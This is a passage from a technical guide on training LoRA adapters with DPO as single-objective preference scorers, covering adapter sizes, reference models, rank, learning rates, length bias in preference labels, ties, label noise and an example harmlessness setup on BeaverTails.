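| MLP gate | 4,096 | 14,336 | 147,456 |
| MLP up | 4,096 | 14,336 | 147,456 |
| MLP down | 14,336 | 4,096 | 147,456 |

The key and value layers are smaller because each group of four query heads shares one key head and one value head. Adapting the query, key and value layers adds 147,456 parameters per block, or 4.7 million over 32 blocks. Adapting all seven layers adds 655,360 per block, or 21 million in total.

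Thinking Machines Lab counts 0.70 billion parameters for a rank-256 adapter on this model, while the dimensions above give 0.67 billion. The difference is the size of an adapter on the final layer, which turns 4,096 numbers into scores for 128,256 possible tokens.

In a 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes. The last column below gives the total storage for five objectives, including the reference model.

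| What is trained | Parameters per objective | Size per objective | Five objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8, query, key and value | 4.7 million | 9 MB | 16.1 GB |
| Rank 8, all linear layers | 21 million | 42 MB | 16.3 GB |
| Rank 64, all linear layers | 168 million | 336 MB | 17.7 GB |
| Rank 256, all linear layers | 671 million | 1.3 GB | 22.8 GB |
| Every weight | 8.03 billion | 16 GB | 96 GB |

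Nearly all the storage in the first two rows is the base model, so a sixth objective would add at most 42 MB. Some tools save adapters as 32-bit numbers, which doubles their size but hardly affects the total. The choice between the 9 MB and 42 MB adapters should therefore depend on which learns better, not on disk space.

*The Value Axis* (2026) used DPO to train 50 rank-16 adapters on Qwen3-8B, each to prefer one arbitrary item, such as a bolt cutter, over other items. On 160 prompts with alternatives not seen in training, the adapters raised the average rate of choosing the preferred item from 27% to 88%. By the same arithmetic as above, each adapter has about 44 million parameters, so all 50 take up about 4.4 GB, against roughly 820 GB for 50 full copies of the model. The experiment shows that small adapters on one base model can store many separate preferences. However, it tested what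 the models chose, not how they scored other models' responses, and a preference for one item is much simpler than an objective such as helpfulness.

### The base model as the reference

With LoRA, the software computes a response's log-probability under the trained model with the adapter switched on, and under the reference model with it switched off. Both passes use the same frozen weights in memory, so the software doesn't need a second copy of the model.

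LoRA saves the most memory during training. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 16 GB of memory per billion parameters for full fine-tuning, because the optimiser stores several extra numbers for each weight it changes. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 GB, plus another 16 GB for a separate reference model. A LoRA run holds the 16 GB base model, about a third of a gigabyte for a 21-million-parameter adapter and its optimiser data, and the intermediate results of the calculation. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports training a DPO adapter for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 preference pairs in roughly six hours, on one GPU with 40 GB of memory.

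Full fine-tuning can avoid keeping the reference model in memory during training. Mintlify's *dpo trainer*, a copy of the documentation for the training library TRL, describes an option to compute all the reference log-probabilities in advance and then discard the reference model. This works because the training responses are known beforehand. But a scorer rates new responses, so it needs the reference model again after training. With LoRA, the reference model is the base model without an adapter, so a single pass through it gives a response's reference log-probability for every objective trained from that base model.

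Developers who only want to generate text often merge the adapter by adding (α/r)BA to W once and storing the result. The merged model runs as fast as the original. For a scorer, merging removes the adapter's main advantage, because the merged weights no longer contain a separate reference model and each objective takes up 16 GB again.

Sources disagree about whether LoRA also saves computation. He and colleagues state that it adds computation in both training and inference. This is true of inference with an unmerged adapter, though at rank 8 the extra work in a 4,096 × 4,096 layer is only about 0.4%. For training, Thinking Machines Lab counts the operations and finds that LoRA reduces computation. Full fine-tuning multiplies by a matrix the size of W three times: to compute the output, to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and to compute the gradient for W itself. LoRA skips the last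 of these, so it needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic. DPO adds a pass through the reference model in both cases, which raises LoRA's share to about three-quarters. Training time also depends on how efficiently the hardware handles many small matrices.

### When the reference is itself an adapter

Developers often apply DPO to a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example responses. If they used LoRA for SFT too, the right reference model is the base model plus the SFT adapter. If they instead keep training the SFT adapter with DPO and switch it off to get the reference model, they wrongly get the base model from before SFT.

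Suppose SFT raised the log-probability of a response from −60 to −45. Measured against the original base model with β = 0.1, that response has a score of 1.5 before DPO begins. This score reflects how closely the response resembles the SFT examples, which usually differs between two responses to the same prompt. An initial loss other than 0.693 is a sign of mistakenly using the original base model as the reference.

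Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes two ways to set this up correctly. The developer can load two complete copies of the model, each with the SFT adapter, and train only one, but this loses the memory saving. Alternatively, the developer can merge the SFT adapter into the base model and train a new adapter on top, so that switching off the new adapter gives the SFT model. Merging creates a new 16 GB base model, but all the objectives can share it if they start from the same SFT model.

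Another option is to save the SFT adapter as a file and load it twice. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) did this on Qwen3-4B in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. They trained one copy further on preference pairs and froze the other to provide the reference probabilities. The two copies are identical at the start, so all scores begin at zero. Each adapter has 26 million parameters and takes up 52 MB. The frozen copy has to stay available for as long as the scorer is in use.

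Mintlify's *peft integration* says the trainer uses the frozen base model as the reference when training an adapter. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* says the default reference is the model's state before DPO training starts. These references are the same for a new adapter, because it starts at zero, but they differ for an existing SFT adapter. In that case, the right reference is the one Hugging Face describes, so Mintlify's wording can mislead.

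### Rank and the amount of data

A low-rank update cannot express every change that full fine-tuning can, so the adapter may make the ranking errors that Gopalan and colleagues found in limited models. How much this matters depends on how much the adapter has to learn.

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with adapters of rank 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate for each. On two supervised datasets, one of general instructions and one of reasoning, high-rank adapters learned about as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The lab concluded that these adapters had run out of capacity.

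They also cite earlier research showing that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and report that memorising a typical dataset takes about 1 bit per token. A rank-8 adapter on all linear layers, with 21 million parameters, could therefore memorise about 42 million tokens. A dataset of 20,000 preference pairs with 300 tokens per response has only 12 million, and a scorer does not need to memorise its data. By this rough estimate, the adapter has ample capacity for a dataset of that size.

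Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity. Each attempt at a problem shows only whether the answer was right, which is about one bit of information, so 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning at that rank in the experiments. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work, reports the same result for a 3-billion-parameter model over 500 training steps.

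This argument applies only partly to DPO. A preference label is also worth at most one bit, but DPO can learn from the wording of the responses too. In reinforcement learning the policy writes its own attempts, whereas other models or people often write the responses in preference pairs, so the wording contains information that the policy did not already have. DPO therefore probably needs a capacity between those needed for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The guide suggests rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning and 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning, but gives no figure for DPO.

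The direct evidence on DPO suggests that rank makes little difference over the usual range. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B with ordinary DPO and reported scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, of 63.53% at rank 4, 64.37% at rank 16 and 63.84% at rank 64. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to the present use because it trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety, for helpfulness and for both. Ranks 16 and 64 gave roughly the same results over three random seeds. The researchers did not have enough memory to compare these with full fine-tuning. Both studies tested the models' own outputs, not their scores for given responses.

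*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that final training loss fell steadily from 1.127 at rank 4 to 0.991 at rank 32 in adapters trained for a 9-billion-parameter model on 10,000 instructions. The researchers take this as confirmation that higher-rank adapters learn more expressive representations. The lower loss could equally reflect memorisation, because it was measured on training examples that the model went through three times. A developer should therefore choose a rank by the ranking accuracy on held-out pairs.

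### Which layers to adapt

Thinking Machines Lab found that low-rank adapters perform worse on the attention layers alone than on the MLP layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than an MLP-only adapter of rank 128, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention layers to an MLP adapter brought no further gain. The lab saw the same pattern in a model of a different design, on a small dataset and in reinforcement learning. The original LoRA paper of 2021 had recommended adapting only the attention layers, and many developers followed that advice.

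A tentative explanation is that, early in training, the layers with the most parameters have the most influence on how a model learns, and that an adapter can imitate full fine-tuning only if it covers those layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP holds about 81% of the weights in the linear layers of each block.

The 9 MB adapter in the table above leaves out the MLP. A rank-2 adapter on all linear layers would have 5.2 million parameters and take up about the same space, and these results suggest it would work better. However, Thinking Machines Lab compared placements at much higher ranks, and tested supervised learning and reinforcement learning, not DPO. Even the 42 MB version is tiny next to the base model, so there is little reason to leave layers out.

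### The learning rate, and a gap that disappeared

LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab tested 14 models and estimated that the best rate for LoRA is about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times for runs of under 100 steps. The best LoRA rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. A developer who reuses the learning rate from full fine-tuning will probably undertrain the adapter and may wrongly blame the rank.

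The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They ran LoRA and full fine-tuning with 15 random seeds each on 29,095 prompts. They had fixed the learning rates in advance using the tenfold rule, at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. LoRA scored about two percentage points lower in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on safe and on unsafe prompts. They then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation data and repeated the comparison with the best ones.

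| Learning rates | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Lead of full fine-tuning (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 84.63% | 82.57% | 2.06 points (1.17 to 2.95) |
| Chosen by search | 84.07% | 84.45% | −0.37 points (−0.75 to 0.00) |

Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rate, so the tenfold ratio held even though the original rates were too high. High rates hurt LoRA much more than full fine-tuning. LoRA's validation accuracy fell to 68.0% at five times its original rate, while full fine-tuning still reached 83.2%. Lowering the rate also cut LoRA's standard deviation between seeds from 1.99 points to 0.65.

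The multiplier may have contributed. Alderete and colleagues divided α by the square root of the rank, which gave a multiplier of 16. The usual method divides α by the rank itself, which gives a multiplier of 2 for α = 32 at the same rank. A larger multiplier makes the first updates larger at a given learning rate.

The result is strong for this one model and task. Full fine-tuning also led by 2.75 points on a related model that generates text from left to right, as most scorers do. The researchers did not search for better learning rates on that model, so it is unknown whether doing so would have closed that gap too.

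In more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants of LoRA, He and colleagues also found that every variant was far more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings. With suitable settings, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), the methods differed by at most 1.67 points on mathematics and 2.15 on programming across a wide range of ranks. PiSSA was behind plain LoRA at low ranks and 0.33 points ahead at rank 256. That gain hardly justifies the complications PiSSA causes for the reference model.

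### Where full fine-tuning still wins

Earlier studies mostly found that LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues recount that the 2021 LoRA paper reported comparable performance on GPT-3, with 37.7 million trained parameters instead of 175 billion. But according to Alderete and colleagues, a 2022 study with 10 to 20 seeds per method found LoRA 0.7 to 1.9 points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 examples, and a 2023 study found an average deficit of 1.96 points over more than 100 tasks.

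*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025; results first appeared in 2024) tested low-rank adapters on programming and mathematics. Ranks 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning both on about 100,000 instruction examples and on about 20 billion tokens of text. Rank 256 closed the gap only on the instruction examples. The 20-billion-token result fits the capacity argument well, but the instruction result suggests that harder subjects may need a higher rank than 8 or 16. A scorer for mathematical correctness might therefore need a larger adapter than one for politeness.

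A more recent result goes against the finding that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with language models as judges providing the reward. With one judge, LoRA scored 0.295 and full fine-tuning 0.296. With two judges, and cases of strong disagreement left out, LoRA again scored 0.295 but full fine-tuning reached 0.330. LoRA also produced much shorter responses, averaging 1,058 characters in the single-judge runs, compared with 2,930 for full fine-tuning. The adapter may have failed to benefit from the better reward, but the researchers made this comparison only in passing.

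Other results favour LoRA. In *AdaMame* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 60.6% of multilingual mathematics problems correctly after supervised training with LoRA and 59.2% after full fine-tuning. A difference that small could easily come from the random seed.

### Generating and scoring

Nearly all of these studies measured how well a model writes or predicts text, and doing well at that does not guarantee accurate scores. A generator can produce the same answer with somewhat inaccurate probabilities, as long as the most likely token at each step stays the same, whereas an implicit reward adds up the changes in log-probability at every token. Scoring is easier in other ways, because the scorer only has to compare finished responses.

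*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) is the most direct test of scoring. Researchers at Google used LoRA for both the reward model and the policy on six datasets, which included summarisation and helpful and harmless responses. They report performance comparable to full fine-tuning, with reward models that trained up to 90% faster and used up to 50% less memory. These results are encouraging, but the reward models were explicit ones, not trained with DPO.

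The prompt-safety study by Alderete and colleagues also tested judgement, though on single prompts with fixed labels rather than pairs of responses. One of its side results is relevant to DPO, because DPO's implicit reward has to pass through the base model's frozen output layer, while a scoring head is a new layer that training can shape freely. The researchers had expected the frozen layer to handicap LoRA, so they compared a model with a new classification head to one that generated the word "safe" or "unsafe" through the frozen layer. The second model scored 0.67 points higher, a difference well within the noise, so the frozen layer was no obvious obstacle, at least for a one-word verdict.

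None of these studies compared the ranking accuracy of implicit rewards from a LoRA adapter and from a fully fine-tuned model. For now, the case for using small adapters as DPO scorers rests on the results for reward models and on the finding that adapter rank hardly affects DPO-trained generators.

### Changes outside the objective

Two models can do equally well on a task and still differ in other ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, broke trained weight matrices down into their singular vectors, the directions in which a matrix acts, ordered by strength. LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, had added "intruder dimensions", strong directions that were not in the original matrix. When the researchers weakened these directions after training, the model got much better at predicting ordinary text again and lost very little on the task it had been trained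 for.

This matters for a scorer because the implicit reward counts every change in probability, including changes unrelated to the objective. If training on harmlessness also makes the model worse at predicting French, that will affect the harmlessness scores of French responses. Even so, Shuttleworth and colleagues confirm earlier findings that LoRA forgets less overall than full fine-tuning. Weakening the intruder dimensions might make scores reflect the objective more closely, but the researchers tested only its effect on text prediction and task performance.

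They also found that intruder dimensions build up when a LoRA model learns several tasks in sequence, and that such models tend to perform worse. A developer who trained an adapter on helpfulness and then trained the same adapter on harmlessness would run this risk. Training a separate adapter for each objective, always from the same base model, avoids it.

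## Preparing the preference pairs and training the adapter

A DPO adapter learns whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. If the chosen responses in a harmlessness dataset also tend to be shorter, the adapter will reward short responses, because the loss doesn't distinguish harmlessness from length. Most of the effort in training a single-objective scorer therefore goes into preparing the preference pairs.

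### Labels for a single objective

The simplest source of preference pairs is a dataset whose labellers judged each objective separately. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues took questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and sampled several answers to each from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. The answers averaged 61 words. Crowdworkers checked every answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Crowdworkers then ranked each question's answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, with the safety labels in view. Each ranking yields a separate set of preference pairs, so the same two answers can appear in both sets with the preference reversed.

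The harmlessness ranking always placed safe answers above unsafe ones. In the smaller of the two releases, 43% of the roughly 30,000 answers were safe. If safety did not depend on the question, 49% of pairs would contain one safe and one unsafe answer. A scorer that could only tell safe answers from unsafe ones, and guessed on all other pairs, would reach a ranking accuracy of about 74%. Ji and colleagues' harmlessness scorer reached 74.37%. The comparison is rough because some questions draw more unsafe answers than others, so the true share of mixed pairs is probably lower. It is still a good reason to measure accuracy separately on pairs with the same safety label, where the scorer has to judge degrees of harm.

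The helpfulness labels also cover only answers to provocative questions, so a developer who wants to score answers to ordinary requests needs pairs from those as well.

Some datasets rate each response on several attributes instead of ranking responses against each other. *HelpSteer* (2023) covers about 37,100 conversations, with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To make a correctness pair, the developer takes two responses to the same prompt and marks the one with the higher correctness rating as chosen. Unlike a ranking, the ratings also show how much the responses differ in correctness and whether they differ in other attributes.

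If an objective has no labels, an existing reward model can supply them. In *UniARM*, a method for steering a model towards a chosen mix of objectives, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) relabelled 10,000 pairs with two public reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For a second experiment, they sampled dialogues from HH-RLHF and added a reward model for humour. Relabelling is cheap and consistent, but the adapter learns the reward model's mistakes, and accuracy on held-out pairs measures only agreement with that model.

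### How other qualities leak into the labels

Labellers asked to judge one quality still see the whole response, so its other features can influence their ratings. Length is the best-documented influence. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the priorities people state with the ratings they give. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature, although it was not included in the survey of priorities. For the same prompt, model and position, a response one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points per standard deviation, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. Some of the association with length is legitimate, because longer answers often contain more useful information, but these figures do not show how much.

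Labellers' written reasons give a different impression. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the written justifications and found stylistic factors, such as politeness, in only 5.9% of them. The paper attributes this to its instructions, which told labellers to focus on substance. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), however, 31.2% of justifications contained a word related to verbosity, while 16.5% contained one related to helpfulness. The verbosity words include "detailed" and "thorough", which labellers may have used to praise completeness rather than length. Both analyses cover only the reasons that labellers noticed and wrote down.

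Labellers who like a response overall may also rate it highly on every objective. In *HelpSteer*, correctness and coherence each correlate with helpfulness at more than 0.6, compared with 0.26 for verbosity. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports strong correlations between ratings of fluency, factuality and helpfulness, but these use each participant's average over all conversations, so they partly reflect how generous or strict each participant is. Objectives can also be related in themselves, since a wrong answer is seldom helpful. Giving each objective to different labellers can help distinguish these explanations, because one person's overall impression then cannot affect both labels. In BeaverTails, the same person gave both rankings and could see the safety labels while doing so.

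### Measuring the leakage

When two objectives have labels on the same pairs, the developer can count how often the labels agree. If the responses are in random order, unrelated objectives agree 50% of the time. The developer can convert the agreement rate to a correlation by coding the labels as +1 and −1, so 70% agreement becomes a correlation of 0.4.

Label noise makes this figure look better than it is. Two people judging helpfulness in BeaverTails agreed on 62.39% of pairs. If different people labelled helpfulness and harmlessness and their labels agreed 60% of the time, the correlation would be 0.2, even though the labels would be almost as similar as two sets of helpfulness labels. Agreement between objectives should therefore be compared with agreement between labellers on one objective rather than with 100%.

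The simplest test for length is a rule that always picks the longer response. If it matches 62% of the labels, a scorer with an accuracy of 65% may have learned little beyond length. A match of 38% is just as informative, because always picking the shorter response would then match 62%. The developer should also count how often the trained scorer prefers the longer response.

A fuller version fits a small model to several surface features at once, because checking them one at a time can miss combinations. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no correlation between preference and either sentiment (0.017) or politeness (−0.007), but its reward model ranked responses better when it used such features together with the text. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a model fitted to the first turn of each conversation correctly predicted 54.8% of preferences in later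 turns, where both responses came from the same language model. This weak effect suggests that surface features matter less when one model writes both responses.

### Pairs that differ mainly in the target quality

With attribute ratings, the developer can select pairs that differ mainly in the target attribute. A good pair for correctness has two responses of similar length whose ratings differ by at least two points in correctness and by at most one point in every other attribute. Few pairs will pass this filter when the target attribute correlates strongly with others, as helpfulness does with correctness and coherence.

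Balancing the pairs by length is less wasteful. Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 6,200 of 10,000 pairs. The developer can keep all 3,800 pairs with a shorter chosen response and a random 3,800 of the others. On these 7,600 pairs, always picking the longer response does no better than chance. The developer should balance within bands of length difference, because otherwise the pairs with a longer chosen response may have much larger differences than the rest, and length would still help predict which response was chosen.

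The most controlled way to make a preference pair is to edit a response. Hugging Face illustrates its data format with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue" and the rejected response "green". For a factual-accuracy scorer, a developer can make a similar pair from a full-length correct answer by changing one date or name. Tokens before the edit have identical scores in both responses and cancel out of the margin, so the training signal comes from the error and the text after it. Artificial errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make, so edited pairs should supplement natural ones.

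Removing every difference in length can also go too far. If users really find fuller answers more helpful, a helpfulness scorer should reflect that. Balancing length is easier to justify for harmlessness or accuracy, where length is not part of the objective.

### Ties

Labellers often cannot tell which of two responses is better, and developers usually drop such pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this practice on translation and summarisation in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They paired the best with the worst as a clear preference and the two with the closest scores as a tie, labelling the marginally better one as chosen. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training made the models worse at both tasks at almost every distance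 from the reference model.

In the same experiments, however, keeping ties worked better for scoring. The table gives the margins (mean ± standard deviation) on unseen Chinese–English translations, with β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Clear and tied pairs, with a loss for ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

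A margin of 13 means a predicted preference of over 99.99%. The model trained only on clear pairs therefore often predicted a near-certain preference for one of two translations of nearly equal quality. Training on ties brought those margins much closer to zero. Margins on clear pairs also shrank, but their average relative to their spread hardly changed, so that shrinkage is mostly a change of scale.

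The loss for ties in the last row replaces the Bradley–Terry model with one that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. With m as the margin,

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(m-\alpha_{\text{tie}}),\qquad P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\alpha_{\text{tie}}}-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha_{\text{tie}})\,\sigma(-m-\alpha_{\text{tie}})$$

The constant α_tie sets how large the difference between two responses must be for labellers to notice it. It is unrelated to LoRA's α. Chen and colleagues set it to log 3, so that two equal responses tie half the time. At a margin of 2, the first response wins with probability 0.71, ties with probability 0.25 and loses with probability 0.04. For pairs marked as ties, the loss is −log P(tie), which is smallest at a margin of zero.

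A developer who prefers the ordinary loss can include each tied pair twice, once in each order, because the combined loss is also smallest at a margin of zero. BeaverTails asked labellers how certain they were, so its least certain comparisons are good candidates for this. Dropping ties does little harm if the scorer only has to pick the best of several very different responses.

### Label noise

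Agreement between labellers gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. If each labeller is right with probability p and their errors are independent, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 62.39% then implies that p is about 0.75, so about one label in four is wrong. In practice, disagreements concentrate on pairs of similar quality, so the error rate is higher than this for close pairs and lower for clear ones.

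Random errors do less damage than one might expect from that figure. They pull the predicted preferences towards 50%, which shrinks the margins, but with enough data the better response still scores higher. A consistent error, such as a preference for long answers, does not average out however many pairs there are. Removing leakage is therefore a better use of effort than checking individual labels.

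The trainer in Hugging Face's library includes a "robust" loss for a known share ε of flipped labels. Writing ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary loss, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This equals the loss on the correct labels when averaged over random flips. However, the robust loss keeps falling as the margin grows, by about 0.5 per unit of margin when ε is 0.25, whereas the ordinary loss levels off near zero. Training therefore keeps increasing the margin on pairs that the scorer already ranks correctly. The correction also assumes that flips are equally likely on every pair. When labellers disagree because the choice is close, the ordinary loss is better, because the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for that disagreement.

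### The held-out set

The developer needs a validation set to choose settings and a test set to use once at the end. Neither should contain prompts used in training. The smaller BeaverTails release has about four comparisons per question and the larger one about 21, with several crowdworkers judging the same answers. If the developer splits the comparisons at random, answers from the training set will also appear in the test set, and test accuracy will partly measure memorisation.

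The validation and test sets also need to be large enough to measure accuracy precisely. One of Xie and colleagues' experiments used 500 pairs for validation and 1,500 for testing. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard errors are 1.9 and 1.1 percentage points, so 500 validation pairs are too few to reliably distinguish two settings that differ by two points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because pairs that share a prompt are not independent.

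If the developer balances the training pairs by length, the test set should keep its natural mix of lengths, and the developer should report accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen response is shorter. A large gap between this accuracy and the overall accuracy shows that the scorer still relies on length.

### The reference model and the text format

The reference model should be one that could plausibly have written the responses. When both responses are very improbable under the reference model, training can change their log-probabilities a lot just by learning the general style. Those changes are large compared with the difference between the two responses, which is all that the labels describe. Thinking Machines Lab's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of its training service, advises light supervised fine-tuning first if the base model is unlike the data,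 or collecting pairs from the model itself. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem in their harmlessness scorer by using a reproduction of Alpaca-7B as the reference model, since Alpaca-7B had produced the BeaverTails answers.

Alpaca-7B suits the BeaverTails pairs, but it is a weak basis for judging long, sophisticated answers. If the scorer will later judge responses from a newer model, it is better to collect new pairs from that model than to train it on the BeaverTails pairs.

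It is easy to make formatting errors without noticing. The prompt should use the template the base model was trained with, and every complete response should end with the same end-of-text token. The trainer cuts off text beyond a maximum length, which Zhou and colleagues set to 256 tokens for prompt and response together, although BeaverTails answers can run to 512. A harmful passage after the cut doesn't affect the score, so the limit should fit nearly all responses and be the same in training and in use.

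### Published settings

The published settings differ widely. Xie and colleagues trained one DPO adapter per objective for two of the methods they compared with their own. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained models of 2 and 7 billion parameters to test them as scorers. They mention no adapters, so they presumably trained every weight.

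| | Xie and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | Rank 8, α = 16, query, key and value | Rank 64, α = 1, all attention layers | All |
| β | 0.01 | 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 32 | 64 | Not stated |
| Epochs | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Pairs | 8,000 | 10,000 | 22,000 or more |

The learning rates for the adapters are 500 times the one for full fine-tuning, far more than the usual factor of ten. The gap is partly due to α, because the size of an adapter's first update depends on the learning rate multiplied by α. This product is 0.008 for Xie and colleagues and 0.0005 for Zhou and colleagues, so the same nominal rate is effectively 16 times higher in the first case. A learning rate is therefore of little use without its α. Hugging Face suggests a rate of about 10⁻⁵ for DPO adapters, which with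 α = 32 gives a product of 0.00032, close to that of Zhou and colleagues.

Short runs also call for higher learning rates. Xie and colleagues trained their adapters for only 250 steps (8,000 pairs in batches of 32). Their settings are still weak evidence for a scorer, because they judged the models by the responses those models helped generate. Lin and colleagues chose their settings by ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the right test for a scorer.

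Their results suggest that the choice of β, learning rate and number of epochs matters little within a sensible range. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they report accuracies from 78.1% to 80.5% across 12 combinations of β (0.03 or 0.1), learning rate (1 × 10⁻⁶ or 5 × 10⁻⁶) and one to three epochs. The best combination averaged 79.9% in the main experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.7 over three random seeds, so most of the differences between combinations could be chance. At β = 0.1, more epochs improved accuracy at the lower learning rate, but each extra epoch reduced it at the higher rate.

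The log-ratios must differ ten times as much at β = 0.01 as at β = 0.1 to predict the same preference, so the lower value lets the model move very far from the reference model. A small β also shrinks the gradient, but this does not slow training much because Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Chen and colleagues found that models with β = 0.1 were better at telling wins from ties than models with β = 1. They concluded that a high β impedes preference ranking, but their figures do not quite support this. For models trained only on clear pairs, accuracy on such pairs stayed at about 87% across the β values, and the overall drop in accuracy came entirely from failing to recognise ties. Thinking Machines Lab's guide recommends starting at 0.1, which seems reasonable.

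The main advice on batch size is to keep it small. Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some settings, and that a higher rank does not fix this. Hugging Face's guide to that work recommends fewer than 32 examples per step. That figure does not come from DPO runs, so it may not carry over exactly.

### What to log

Hugging Face's trainer records most of the useful quantities by default. The developer should record them for the validation pairs as well as the training pairs.

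| Quantity | Healthy run | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Starts at 0.693, falls, then levels off | Stays at 0.693, or rises on validation pairs |
| Ranking accuracy | Rises and levels off on validation pairs | Nears 100% in training but stalls in validation |
| Margin | Grows, then slows | Keeps growing after accuracy has levelled off |
| Scores of chosen and rejected responses | Move apart | Both fall steeply |
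| Log-probabilities of both responses | Change gradually | Drop by hundreds within a few steps |
| Size of the gradient | Fairly steady | Sudden spikes |

A loss that stays at 0.693 usually means the learning rate is far too low or the adapter's weights are not receiving updates. An accuracy near 0% at the first step is harmless, because every score is still zero and the trainer counts a pair as correct only if the chosen response scores strictly higher.

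Noisy labels set a realistic lower limit on the loss. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect scorer that assigns 75% to the better response in every pair has an average loss of 0.56. A training loss of 0.2 on such data would mean that the adapter is memorising wrong labels. The validation loss can climb above 0.693 while accuracy stays steady, because a few confident errors raise the average more than many correct rankings lower it. The order of the responses may then still be useful, but the predicted probabilities are not.

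The scores of the chosen and rejected responses often both fall during training, and this is not in itself a fault. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically works by making rejected responses less probable rather than making chosen ones more probable. A steep fall in both is more worrying, because the chosen responses are becoming much less probable.

When Chen and colleagues mixed clear and tied pairs, the loss fell on the clear ones and rose on the ties, and the average hid both changes because they offset each other. Separate curves for ties, for pairs with a shorter chosen response and, with BeaverTails, for pairs with the same safety label make such problems visible. Testing a harmlessness adapter against the helpfulness labels during training is also useful. If its accuracy on them moves well away from the level expected from the agreement between the two sets of labels, the adapter is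 learning something other than harmlessness.

### One adapter from start to finish

The following specification is for a harmlessness scorer. It combines the choices above into a starting point, and nobody has tested this exact combination.

The data are 30,144 pairs of answers to 7,774 questions, compared for harmlessness, from the smaller BeaverTails release. The developer assigns 80% of the questions to training and 10% each to validation and testing, which gives about 24,100, 3,000 and 3,000 pairs. Within the training set, the developer groups the pairs by length difference and balances each group so that the chosen answer is longer in half of the pairs. This example assumes that 20,000 training pairs remain after balancing.

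| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Base and reference model | The reproduction of Alpaca-7B, with the adapter on and off |
| Text | The model's own prompt template, up to 640 tokens |
| Adapter | Rank 16, α = 32, all linear layers, no dropout |
| Loss | Ordinary DPO, β = 0.1 |
| Learning rate | Best of 1 × 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Optimiser | AdamW, with a short warm-up and then a linear decline |
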